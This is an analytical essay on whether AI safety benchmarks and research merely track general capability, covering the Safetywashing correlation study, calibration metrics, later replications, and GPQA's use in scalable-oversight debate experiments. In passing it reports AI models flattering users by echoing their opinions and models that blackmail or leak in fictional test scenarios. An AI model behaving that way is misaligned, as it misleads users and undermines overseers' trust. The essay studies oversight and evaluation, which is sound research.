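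Even then, the verdict depends on the researchers' method. A model that evaluates actions by their consequences has to predict those consequences, and building a better predictor for this purpose is capability research. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore want researchers to rely on the world knowledge in existing models.

Hendrycks and Mazeika are too optimistic about automating moral philosophy. They hope for systems that produce original philosophical insights, and they think this work can have little spillover into capabilities as long as nobody tries to build a system that is good at research in general. They warn that badly directed work could have a lot of spillover. But it is hard to see how a model could write an important philosophy paper without being good at finding objections, checking arguments and revising a draft, which are useful in most other research too.

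Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into three parts. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, calibration means being as confident as one's record justifies, and honesty means saying what one believes. A model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible is inaccurate if its belief about the mushroom is wrong, and dishonest if its belief is right but it says what the user seemed to want to hear. It is badly calibrated if it states 99 percent confidence in such cases but is right only 70 percent of the time. Accuracy is a general capability, but calibration and honesty count as safety goals, so a researcher who wants to avoid spillover should work on those two instead.

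The choice of metric can undo this separation. A common measure of probability estimates is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always claims 90 percent confidence has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. A third model that is right 90 percent of the time but always claims to be certain scores 0.10, far better than the second, although it is the only one of the three that is overconfident. A team that optimised the Brier score could report progress on calibration when it had mostly raised accuracy. Hendrycks and Woodside instead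 recommend measures of calibration error, which compare stated confidence with the actual success rate and would give the first two models the same perfect score.

### Difficulties with the rule

The formula works only if someone knows the trend. Image classification was a favourable case, since researchers had already trained many classifiers on the same photographs and published their accuracy. Only a handful of people were working on power-avoiding models in 2022, so there weren't enough comparable models to estimate f(c). In 2024 another study calculated how closely many safety benchmarks follow capability. Even a well-measured trend has some scatter, so a gain of a point or two may be due to chance. The trend also shifts over time as developers build safety methods into ordinary models. The 88 percent figure assumes that the trend stays linear all the way to perfect accuracy, which nobody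 can check until a model reaches it.

A bigger problem is that the test can't detect effects outside the chosen benchmark. Much work on anomaly detection and calibration leaves the model's answers unchanged by design, so a before-and-after accuracy test would find no spillover even if the new score were very useful for active learning. The faster text generation in the games project wouldn't show up in an accuracy test either. Honesty research carries a similar risk, because a lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally use, and developers could then draw on that knowledge to get more advanced behaviour. Hendrycks and Woodside point out this risk and suggest studying how a model represents truth rather than querying what it knows, which might help.

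Another objection is that safer products sell better and so help to pay for more powerful AI. The posts accept this but consider the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same objection would apply to talking about existential risk, which also draws attention and investment to AI, and that this is no reason to keep quiet about it.

The second reply is convincing against anyone who wants to avoid every possible acceleration. The first is an estimate without numbers, and it is probably truer of some methods than others. The test would give the same clean result to a better anomaly detector for a laboratory benchmark, which would do little for chatbot sales, and to a method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, which could turn a demonstration into a product.

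### Papers that used the sheet

A few papers adopted the sheet. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, including Hendrycks, offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, and the same amount for the best papers.

The frankest sheet is in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on reward modelling with human judges who have different areas of expertise. In reward modelling, one model learns to predict human judgements, and its predictions then guide the training of another. The researchers write that they hope to make this training more capable, partly to help with alignment research. They also write that reward modelling has already brought remarkable improvements in language generation, and that further progress could hasten existential risk. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, this comes close to an admission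 of failure. The sheet has no pass mark, so the researchers were free to publish anyway, and they did.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) is the one case where worry about spillover clearly changed a paper. Its answer to question 9 is "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." This takes little effort and avoids much of the damage that withholding a whole paper would do to a student's career. But readers can't tell what the researchers removed or whether it would have mattered. The researchers also concede that later attempts to make models pass their checks may improve capabilities.

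The remaining answers are less informative. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) is a conceptual paper with nothing to measure, and it argues that it could hasten capabilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and controlling a model's internal states, answers question 9 by stating that the work mainly improves transparency and control, without comparing this to its effect on capabilities. Its answer to question 10 raises the concern that people may become less afraid of deceptive AI and race harder to build it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has the easiest case because unlearning removes specific abilities from a model. Hendrycks is a co-author of the last two papers, so they are weak evidence that the idea spread beyond his circle.

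None of the five papers gives a capability score in its answer to question 9, though a paper may report one elsewhere. The WMDP paper, from March 2024, appears to be the last to include a sheet. Silva counts 580 safety papers at the leading conferences that year, and there is no sign that any of those conferences required the sheet, so most researchers probably never had to consider its questions.

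## Measuring how far safety benchmarks track capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika could apply their test to anomaly detection because they had a trend line for image classifiers. In 2024 both joined a larger team that looked for similar trends in language models. For *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the team ran dozens of models on a wide range of safety benchmarks and calculated how closely the scores followed general capability. Scores on about half of the benchmarks followed it closely.

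Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They think it happens when researchers accept almost anything from a well-known safety team as safety research, when companies advertise safety scores that rise with every larger model, and when grant applicants describe capability work as safety to please a funder. In each case people rely on the work's declared aim, and Ren and colleagues wanted a measurement instead.

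### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues first ran 26 open-weight chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects; GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; and several tests of common sense. The results form a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The team rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.

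Next, they reduced each row to a single number by principal component analysis. This method takes a weighted sum of the 12 rescaled scores and chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Benchmarks that rise and fall together get large weights, and those that correlate weakly with the others get small ones. The resulting score captures 70.8 percent of the variation in the table. If the 12 benchmarks were unrelated, the score would capture about a twelfth, or somewhat more by chance, so there is good reason to call the score general capability. For 27 base models, which have only been trained to predict text, the score captures 78.3 percent.

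Each model then has a capability score and a score on a safety benchmark. The last step is to compare the models' rankings on the two scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only each model's position. The table below gives the real capability scores of five of the 26 models. The safety scores are invented, because the paper doesn't list them model by model.

| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score (invented) | Safety rank | Difference in rank, squared |
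|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 1 | 71 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 1.21 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.72 | 3 | 58 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 4 | 62 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

(A negative capability score only means that a model is below the average of the 26.) When there are no ties, the correlation for n models is

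ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 percent. Identical orders would give 100 percent and exactly opposite orders −100 percent. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the result, so if the smallest Qwen model scored 10 instead of 40, it would still be 80 percent.

As a check, the team also correlated benchmark scores with the computing used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. The results are similar for most of the benchmarks that correlate highly with capability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the correlation is 78.7 percent with capability and 79.8 percent with computing. A developer could therefore expect to raise its score just by training a larger model on more text.

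### What the numbers say

These are the main results for chat models.

| Benchmark or measure | What a model has to do for a high safety score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Hold short conversations that another language model rates highly | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Judge everyday situations by common moral standards | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choose the true answer where many people believe a false one | 81.2% |
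| GPQA | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 77.7% |
| Brier score | Give probabilities close to what turns out to be right | 95.5% (with accuracy) |
| RMS calibration error | Be as confident as its success rate justifies | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventures without seeking power or doing harm | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Answer without repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
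| WMDP | Get questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking wrong | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The two calibration rows give the correlation with MMLU accuracy because the team didn't use the general capability score there. GPQA is on the list because its makers meant it for scalable oversight experiments.

Ren and colleagues adjusted every safety score so that higher means safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models look safer on the benchmark, and a negative one means that they look less safe. The correlation for sycophancy is negative because more capable chat models agree with the user's opinion more often. For WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, the team counted wrong answers as safe. More capable models know more about almost everything, so the strongly negative correlation is unsurprising. The correlation for MACHIAVELLI is less informative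 than it seems, because the models' scores on it hardly differ.

The team judged the size of the correlations by comparing them with those between pairs of capability benchmarks, which average 67.5 percent with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The maths scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. A safety benchmark in this range is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. MATH, a set of competition problems and one of the 12 capability benchmarks, correlates with the capability score at only 61.5 percent, so by this measure ETHICS is a better test of general capability than MATH.

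Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40 percent, but they don't derive this threshold from anything. Several benchmarks fall between 40 percent and the average of 67.5. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, is at 62.1 percent, and a test of following exact instructions is at 57.8. The correlations are also uncertain because the sample has only 26 models. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70 percent. Even this range assumes that the models are independent, and eight of the 26 are Qwen 1.5 in different sizes. The results for ETHICS and WMDP are far enough from the threshold that this uncertainty doesn't matter, but it would be unwise to make much of the difference between a benchmark at 33 percent and one at 46.

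The threshold also applies only to positive correlations. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing, and they are right that nobody can improve the score just by training a more capable model. But the score still has a very strong negative correlation with capability, and a team could raise it by damaging the model. Requiring a better safety score was enough to rule out the damaged image classifier, but it would not rule out a damaged model here, so a researcher also has to show that the model's other abilities are intact.

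### Why the subject of a benchmark is a poor guide

Ren and colleagues concluded that one mostly can't predict a benchmark's correlation with capability by thinking about its subject. For example, BBQ is a test of social bias, but its two versions correlate with capability in opposite directions. In the ambiguous version, a question might describe a man and a woman who both go to the gym and ask which of them is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, and an unbiased model should say so. In the disambiguated version, it does. The ambiguous version has a correlation of −37.3 percent with capability, and the disambiguated version has one of 76.8 percent because finding an answer in a text is ordinary reading comprehension. BBQ's developers had explained the difference, but Google DeepMind still reported the disambiguated score as a safety result for its Gemma models.

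Tests of resistance to attack also differ in their correlation with capability. ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool the language models of its time, has a correlation of 81.5 percent. Three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse, have correlations between −28.4 and −42.8 percent. For image models, accuracy on naturally difficult photographs has a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to images that an attacker has altered by calculation has a correlation of −41.8 percent.

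It seems that scores on tests of moral knowledge track capability and scores on tests of moral behaviour don't. A model needs to understand a situation to classify it correctly in ETHICS, but that understanding won't stop it from flattering a user. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn readers not to rely on it without measuring. The warning is sensible, though they may underrate intuition, since most people who looked at the questions in GPQA would have guessed that better models answer more of them correctly.

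### How the metric decides the answer

The two results on calibration differ by 75 points although they come from the same models and the same questions. The reason is in the algebra of the Brier score. Suppose a model states confidence c in its answer, and answers with that confidence are right a share a of the time. The squared error is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong, so on average it is

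a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The term (a − c)² is the calibration error, the squared gap between the model's accuracy and its confidence. Averaging it over all confidence levels and taking the square root gives the RMS (root mean square) calibration error. The refinement term, a(1 − a), shrinks as accuracy rises from one half towards 1, whether or not the model's confidence is justified.

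In the earlier Brier score example, the overconfident model, which was right 90 percent of the time, has a calibration error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a refinement term of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The calibrated model, which was right 60 percent of the time, has a calibration error of zero and a refinement term of 0.24. When models differ this much in accuracy, the refinement term far outweighs the calibration error, which explains the correlation of 95.5 percent.

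A model that guesses among four options is right 25 percent of the time. Its a(1 − a) is lower than that of a calibrated model that is right 50 percent of the time, so the guesser would look better. Ren and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the options, which avoids this problem. For a calibrated model that spreads its remaining confidence evenly over the other three options, that version improves steadily as accuracy rises from 25 to 100 percent.

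The 20.1 percent figure for RMS calibration error is for MMLU. On medical exam questions it is 38.6 percent, and on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, it is 47.9 percent, which is above the team's own threshold. The Brier score's figure is much higher on every dataset, so the two measures do differ, but calibration is less separate from accuracy than the MMLU figure alone suggests.

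TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depends on the metric. The 81.2 percent in the table is for the multiple-choice version. When models answer the same questions in their own words and a grader checks only whether the answers are true, the correlation is 32.8 percent. A model can do well on that metric by declining to comment. When the grader also requires the answers to be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9 percent, so whether truthfulness counts as a capability depends partly on whether non-answers get credit.

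### A correlation is not the effect of a research result

These correlations compare different models with one another. They don't measure spillover, which is the change in capability, c₁ − c₀, that a particular method produces in a given model. It would therefore be a mistake to use them to classify work on ETHICS as capability research and work on sycophancy as safety research.

A researcher can improve a safety score that is highly correlated with capability without making a model more capable. Suppose she rescales the overconfident model's confidence from 100 to 90 percent, which is how often it is right. Its Brier score improves from 0.10 to 0.09, but its answers, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same. The 95.5 percent correlation between Brier score and accuracy doesn't show whether her method improves accuracy. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score may isolate calibration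 when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they still recommend using RMS calibration error instead.

Safety research can also advance capability when its benchmark correlates negatively with capability. Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy, which had a correlation of −66.8 percent, and finds a much cheaper way to write good training examples. Its models flatter users less, but another group could use the same technique to write examples in mathematics and programming. The spillover comes from the technique, regardless of which benchmark the team tested it on.

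A researcher can use the correlation to judge how carefully to read her own results. If the correlation is high, the trend line f(c) rises reliably, and she has to subtract the expected gain before claiming any progress. If it is near zero, a gain in the safety score is unlikely to be a by-product of greater capability. In both cases she still has to measure capability before and after.

Ren and colleagues sometimes forget this distinction. They conclude that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability, because scores on GPQA and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, correlate highly with general capability. That may be true, but the correlations only show that accuracy on these two benchmarks can't be used to tell whether an oversight method did anything beyond making the system more competent. To show that the methods themselves improve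 general capability, the team would have had to test them.

Their advice on what to work on is based on a different argument, which they call the bitter lesson for AI safety research, after an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton on how methods that use growing computing power overtake cleverer ones. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, developers will deliver it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. For anyone who expects this trend to continue, that is a good reason to avoid benchmarks that correlate with capability. But a team that spends two years on a problem that would have solved itself has wasted its effort without necessarily helping anyone build a more capable model.

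As Ren and colleagues stress, a low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses their data and code, compares nine of the benchmarks that came out as resistant to safetywashing. Scores on the three sets of jailbreaks correlate with one another, but most of the others hardly correlate at all. The benchmarks may measure several unrelated kinds of safety, or some of them may measure very little, and their correlations with capability can't show which is true.

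### Objections and replies

The team published a shorter version of its argument online as *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where readers raised several objections. One reader asked about slope. The paper mentions in passing that a benchmark is most open to misuse if its score rises steeply with capability, but it reports rank correlations, which ignore steepness. If the best model scores 52 and the worst 50, the correlation can be 100 percent even though nobody would advertise the difference. An author agreed that the team hadn't thought hard about slopes and had chosen correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks. The author added that where scores barely vary between models, a targeted safety method will often stand out clearly even if the correlation is high.

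A more serious objection was that the correlations reflect the history of AI development and may be weak evidence about the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have had more safety research to draw on, so the two kinds of score could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began to remove knowledge of weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. The reader also pointed out that someone could deliberately lower a correlation by including more models with special safety training.

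The five-model example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose the capability scores and the benchmark questions stay the same, but a new safety method raises Mistral 7B's safety score from 58 to 80. The squared differences in rank now add up to 8, and the correlation falls from 80 to 60 percent. If the same method also raises Llama-2 7B's safety score from 62 to 85, the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation falls to zero.

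The author conceded the point, replying that correlations don't establish an intrinsic or causal connection and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The team regards them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. The author also thought the method works best among models trained with the same mix of techniques. The paper's results support this. The ambiguous version of BBQ has a correlation of 30.8 percent among base models and −37.3 percent among chat models, and for handwritten jailbreaks the figures are −79.2 and −31.4 percent.

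The same reader asked why the team used principal component analysis instead of a plain average of the capability scores. The author answered that the method gives more weight to benchmarks that better distinguish between models, and suspected that an average would give much the same results. That seems likely, since nearly all the capability benchmarks correlate with one another.

The exchange doesn't resolve a tension in the team's position. Its members want researchers to work on benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability, but they also write that the ideal safety technique would make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If every developer adopted such a technique, the correlations would rise. A high correlation can therefore be a sign that safety research succeeded, which complicates the proposal in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* for a fund that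 would use this correlation to decide what to pay for.

### Newer models

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies used newer models and different methods, and they generally confirm that how closely safety scores track capability depends on the benchmark and the metric.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 10 percent between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much better on safety than most models with higher ratings. Ren and colleagues had treated LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark of alignment with human preferences. *PropensityBench* uses it to measure general capability, which somewhat supports their view that it tracks capability.

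In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to examine four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The score's correlation with MMLU is 71 percent if it gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 16 percent if it is the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe. As with the Brier score, a researcher could make the benchmark appear strongly or weakly related to capability by choosing the metric.

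They also found that correlations based on only a few models are unreliable. The correlation between MMLU and the recognition of safe records was 85 percent with nine models but fell to 16 percent with 20. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to conflict when tested on seven models, with a correlation of −64 percent, but seemed unrelated when tested on 18, with a correlation of 2 percent. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 models would give a correlation of at least 50 percent, positive or negative. A university group that can afford to test only a handful of models should be slow to claim that its new benchmark is independent of capability.

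Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −44 percent between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, based on 21 models. With 40 models the correlation was −16 percent, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the difference was real.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), by Desai, Truong and colleagues, comes closest to repeating the 2024 study. They ran 53 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek V4-flash, on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the analysis. They grouped these by subject and compared how strongly the model rankings agree within and between groups, rather than calculating a single capability score.

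Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour track capability benchmarks more closely than they track safety benchmarks on other subjects. The difference is small, about 4 percentage points if one ignores the signs. It is also 4 points among models released before October 2024 and 6 points among later ones, so the pattern isn't an artefact of old, weak models. Accuracy on BBQ again behaves more like a test of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a list by Desai and colleagues.

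Their most troublesome finding for the 2024 study is that the format of benchmarks predicted agreement between them better than their subject did. Benchmarks where a language model grades free answers tend to rank models alike, whatever their subject. In the 2024 results, ETHICS, GPQA and the main version of TruthfulQA all have fixed answers, as most of the capability benchmarks do, while the jailbreak tests rely on free answers. Part of the gap in how closely these two groups track capability may therefore come from the format. Format can't explain the whole gap, because MT-Bench follows capability closely even though a language model grades its free answers too.

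Among these newer models, benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, a group that includes WMDP, still have a strongly negative correlation with capability. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of its 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so a very capable model can get the same score as one that knows little about weapons. If more developers train their best models to refuse such questions, the correlation will weaken or even turn positive, as the reader of the online post predicted, even though the models may know more about weapons than before.

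## Test sets by university safety researchers that became capability benchmarks

People known for safety research wrote at least two of the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score. Hendrycks led the teams that created MMLU and MATH while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, began as a tool for scalable oversight, and frontier developers now use it to advertise how well their models do at science.

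Test sets are an unusual case for researchers trying to avoid spillover, because publishing one doesn't change any model. A researcher who compared a model's capabilities with and without the benchmark, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for new methods, would find no difference. Any effect a benchmark has on capabilities comes from how other people later use it.

### Questions that experts can answer and skilled outsiders can't

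David Rein and seven colleagues, at New York University and elsewhere, released GPQA in November 2023. Rein says in an interview in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* that scalable oversight was a major motivation for it. Rein and his colleagues hoped that questions this difficult would allow "realistic scalable oversight experiments", according to a passage from the GPQA paper quoted by Ren and colleagues.

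Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe a design for such experiments called sandwiching, which Samuel Bowman, one of GPQA's authors, had helped to formalise. The model's ability lies between that of a weaker and a stronger group of people. The weaker group tries to match the stronger one using only the model's help. One simple way to express the result is

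share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unassisted score) / (expert score − unassisted score)

If non-experts answer 34 percent of the questions correctly alone and 50 percent with the model, and experts answer 65 percent correctly, the model's help has closed about half of the gap. This measurement only works if the gap is wide. If the non-experts could already answer the questions, the model would have little to add, and if the experts couldn't, nobody would know which answers were right. The non-experts also have to be skilled and motivated, because otherwise the experiment might only show that a model helps people who weren't trying.

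The 34 and 65 percent are GPQA's real figures. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he says that many experts reviewed each question and also tried one another's, and that physicists, for example, found the chemistry questions very hard. The non-experts were doctoral candidates in other fields, with an incentive to do well. The leaderboard site Steel.dev reports that they could use the web freely for more than 30 minutes, which is why GPQA calls its questions "Google-proof". Their 34 percent is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The experts scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they identified afterwards.

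Writing such questions is expensive, and many oversight experiments create the gap artificially instead. Experiments with QuALITY, the test of understanding long texts, don't let the judge read the text. Kenton and colleagues object that people will probably also lag behind advanced AI in reasoning and knowledge, which hiding the text doesn't capture. GPQA was meant to provide a gap in reasoning and knowledge.

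### Use in oversight experiments

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used GPQA for its original purpose, but with language models instead of human judges. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a judge, usually a weaker model, decides between them. In a consultancy, a single copy argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge questions it. The team tested both methods on nine question sets, using 128 questions from each and reducing every question to one right and one wrong answer.

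GPQA appeared in two versions. In one, the debaters could quote from an article that explained the answer, but the judge never saw the article. In the other, nobody had an article, so the debaters' only advantage was knowing more or reasoning better.

Debate beat consultancy on every set, but the team admits that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a better baseline, and debate improved on that when the debaters had an article and the judge didn't. On the sets without images or articles, which include the plain version of GPQA, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing. This was disappointing, but safety researchers needed to know that a leading proposal for scalable oversight had hardly helped with the kind of gap Rein's team had in mind.

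Other oversight experiments have probably used GPQA too, but debate researchers seem to have relied more on QuALITY. Most of the earlier debate experiments that Kenton and colleagues review used QuALITY, some of them before GPQA existed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), published two months after their paper, also used it.

GPQA's popularity may since have made it less useful for oversight. An experiment can show that debate helps a judge only if the judge doesn't already know the answer, and a model may have seen a famous question during training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) based its debates on ten scientific and technological discoveries and controlled for prior knowledge in both people and models. Human judges improved from 41 to 58 percent after a debate, while the results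 for weaker models were mixed. To repeat this with GPQA, a safety researcher would first have to make sure the judges hadn't seen the questions before.

### Use in model announcements

Frontier developers adopted GPQA far more widely. They mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen for difficulty and quality. Epoch AI compared published Diamond scores with its own test runs for the best available model from each of eight developers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had reported a score themselves. The eighth, Mistral, had endorsed another evaluator's result. The published scores agreed well with Epoch's.

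*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of its flagship model, still lists GPQA Diamond, in a table headed "Academic" with tests of research mathematics and scientific computing. Astra scores 96.0 percent, and the five rival and older models beside it score between 92.6 and 95.3. GPQA is not among the six measures of unsafe or misleading behaviour in another table, headed "Alignment". OpenAI evidently regards GPQA as a capability benchmark, and the test's high correlation with general capability in the 2024 study supports that view.

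By now the test can hardly separate the best models. The range from 92.6 to 96.0 percent is about seven questions out of 198. Burnham considers GPQA saturated since the winter of 2025, after about two years, which he thinks is a good run for a benchmark that predates today's reasoning models. (Comparing Astra's score with the experts' 65 percent is rough, because Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives that figure for the full set and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives it for the subset.)

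Critics have also questioned what GPQA scores mean. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an online essay, argues that the questions test how well a model retrieves information, and that people who quote the scores misrepresent them. Burnham is confident only that a model with a high score can answer other questions of the same sort. But retrieving graduate-level science better than a search engine does is useful across many tasks, so GPQA is still a test of general capabilities even if these critics are right.

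Rein's team could probably have foreseen this use, because the properties that suit GPQA to oversight experiments also make it a good capability benchmark. The questions are hard and have definite answers, and a search engine doesn't help much. It is difficult to imagine a version that would have served oversight researchers equally well without also being useful to developers who wanted to show off a new model.

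### MMLU, MATH and ETHICS

Unlike GPQA, MMLU and MATH had capability as their stated subject from the start. Hendrycks and his co-authors released MMLU in September 2020, when language models were beginning to do too well on older tests such as GLUE. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from international law to nutrition, and people had downloaded it more than 100 million times by July 2024. MATH tests competition mathematics. A funder who sorted projects by aim could have called GPQA safety research, but would have had to look at the researchers' wider motives to say the same of MMLU.

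Hendrycks also led the work on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement from the same research group as MMLU and MATH. Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, count MMLU and MATH among the benchmarks that define general capability and ETHICS among the safety benchmarks. However, ETHICS scores closely follow general capability, so although the test's subject is safety, it is much less clear that it measures safety separately from capability.

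Hendrycks kept building hard exams after he proposed the rule against spillover. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in many subjects. Hendrycks has said the idea followed a conversation with Elon Musk, who found existing tests such as MMLU too easy. OpenAI's announcement lists the exam directly below GPQA. Astra scored 57.2 percent on it, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0, so OpenAI can use the exam to see where its model could still improve.

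One defence of this record is that measuring a capability is different from improving it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own test for spillover needs a capability score, and the 2024 study couldn't have been done without MMLU and similar benchmarks. But this defence holds only if measuring a capability doesn't do much to improve it.

### How a benchmark can speed up capability research

In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* ("EV" is expected value), a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one participant briefly makes the case against benchmarks. The participant thinks benchmarks slightly speed up AI development by giving companies a clear target, a ranking to lead, and better tools to measure progress, and by encouraging investment.

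Benchmarks make it faster to compare versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 20 ways of fine-tuning a model and wants the one that makes it best at chemistry. A program can grade all 20 versions on a benchmark in an afternoon, whereas chemists would otherwise have to read thousands of answers. How much this helps depends on the number of questions in the benchmark. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error of a score is roughly 3.6 percentage points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.4 points on MMLU. GPQA Diamond can therefore detect a large improvement, but it is much less useful for detecting the small ones that make up most of a developer's daily work.

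There is some evidence that developers use benchmarks in this way. Kenton and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and so are in a position to know, write that evaluation benchmarks help developers select approaches to fine-tuning. They suspect this is one reason their judges were better at answering questions directly than at weighing a debate, since most benchmarks test direct answers. If they are right, capability benchmarks have pulled training towards exam questions and away from weighing debates, a skill that scalable oversight needs.

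Rein now works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says in their joint interview that AI companies create synthetic training data to target benchmarks. She adds that people tend to overfit to narrow benchmarks, so scores rise faster than the ability the test was supposed to measure. A few years ago, she recalls, models were at PhD level according to benchmarks but weren't helpful for anything she tried. Overfitting makes a benchmark less informative, but it also weakens the charge of spillover, because work on one exam's peculiarities does little for general capabilities.

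The scores alone can't show whether GPQA sped up capability research. In Epoch's runs, a Mistral model from July 2024 scored 51 percent on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 84.5 percent. Burnham notes a large jump around OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models also improved quickly in mathematics, so a general advance in training explains much of the rise, whether or not anyone was trying to raise GPQA scores.

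Barnes adds a statistical reason to distrust fast gains on a new benchmark. Benchmark makers often choose tasks that current models do unusually badly. Later models tend to do better on those tasks even if nobody works on improving them, just as pupils picked for one terrible exam result usually do better in the next exam.

A fairer test would compare progress on GPQA with progress on equally difficult unpublished questions. If GPQA scores rose faster, developers had probably targeted it, and the extra gain didn't extend to the other questions. If both rose at the same rate, GPQA may have made no difference, or it may have helped developers improve their models generally. The second possibility is the spillover safety researchers worry about, and this comparison couldn't distinguish it from no effect.

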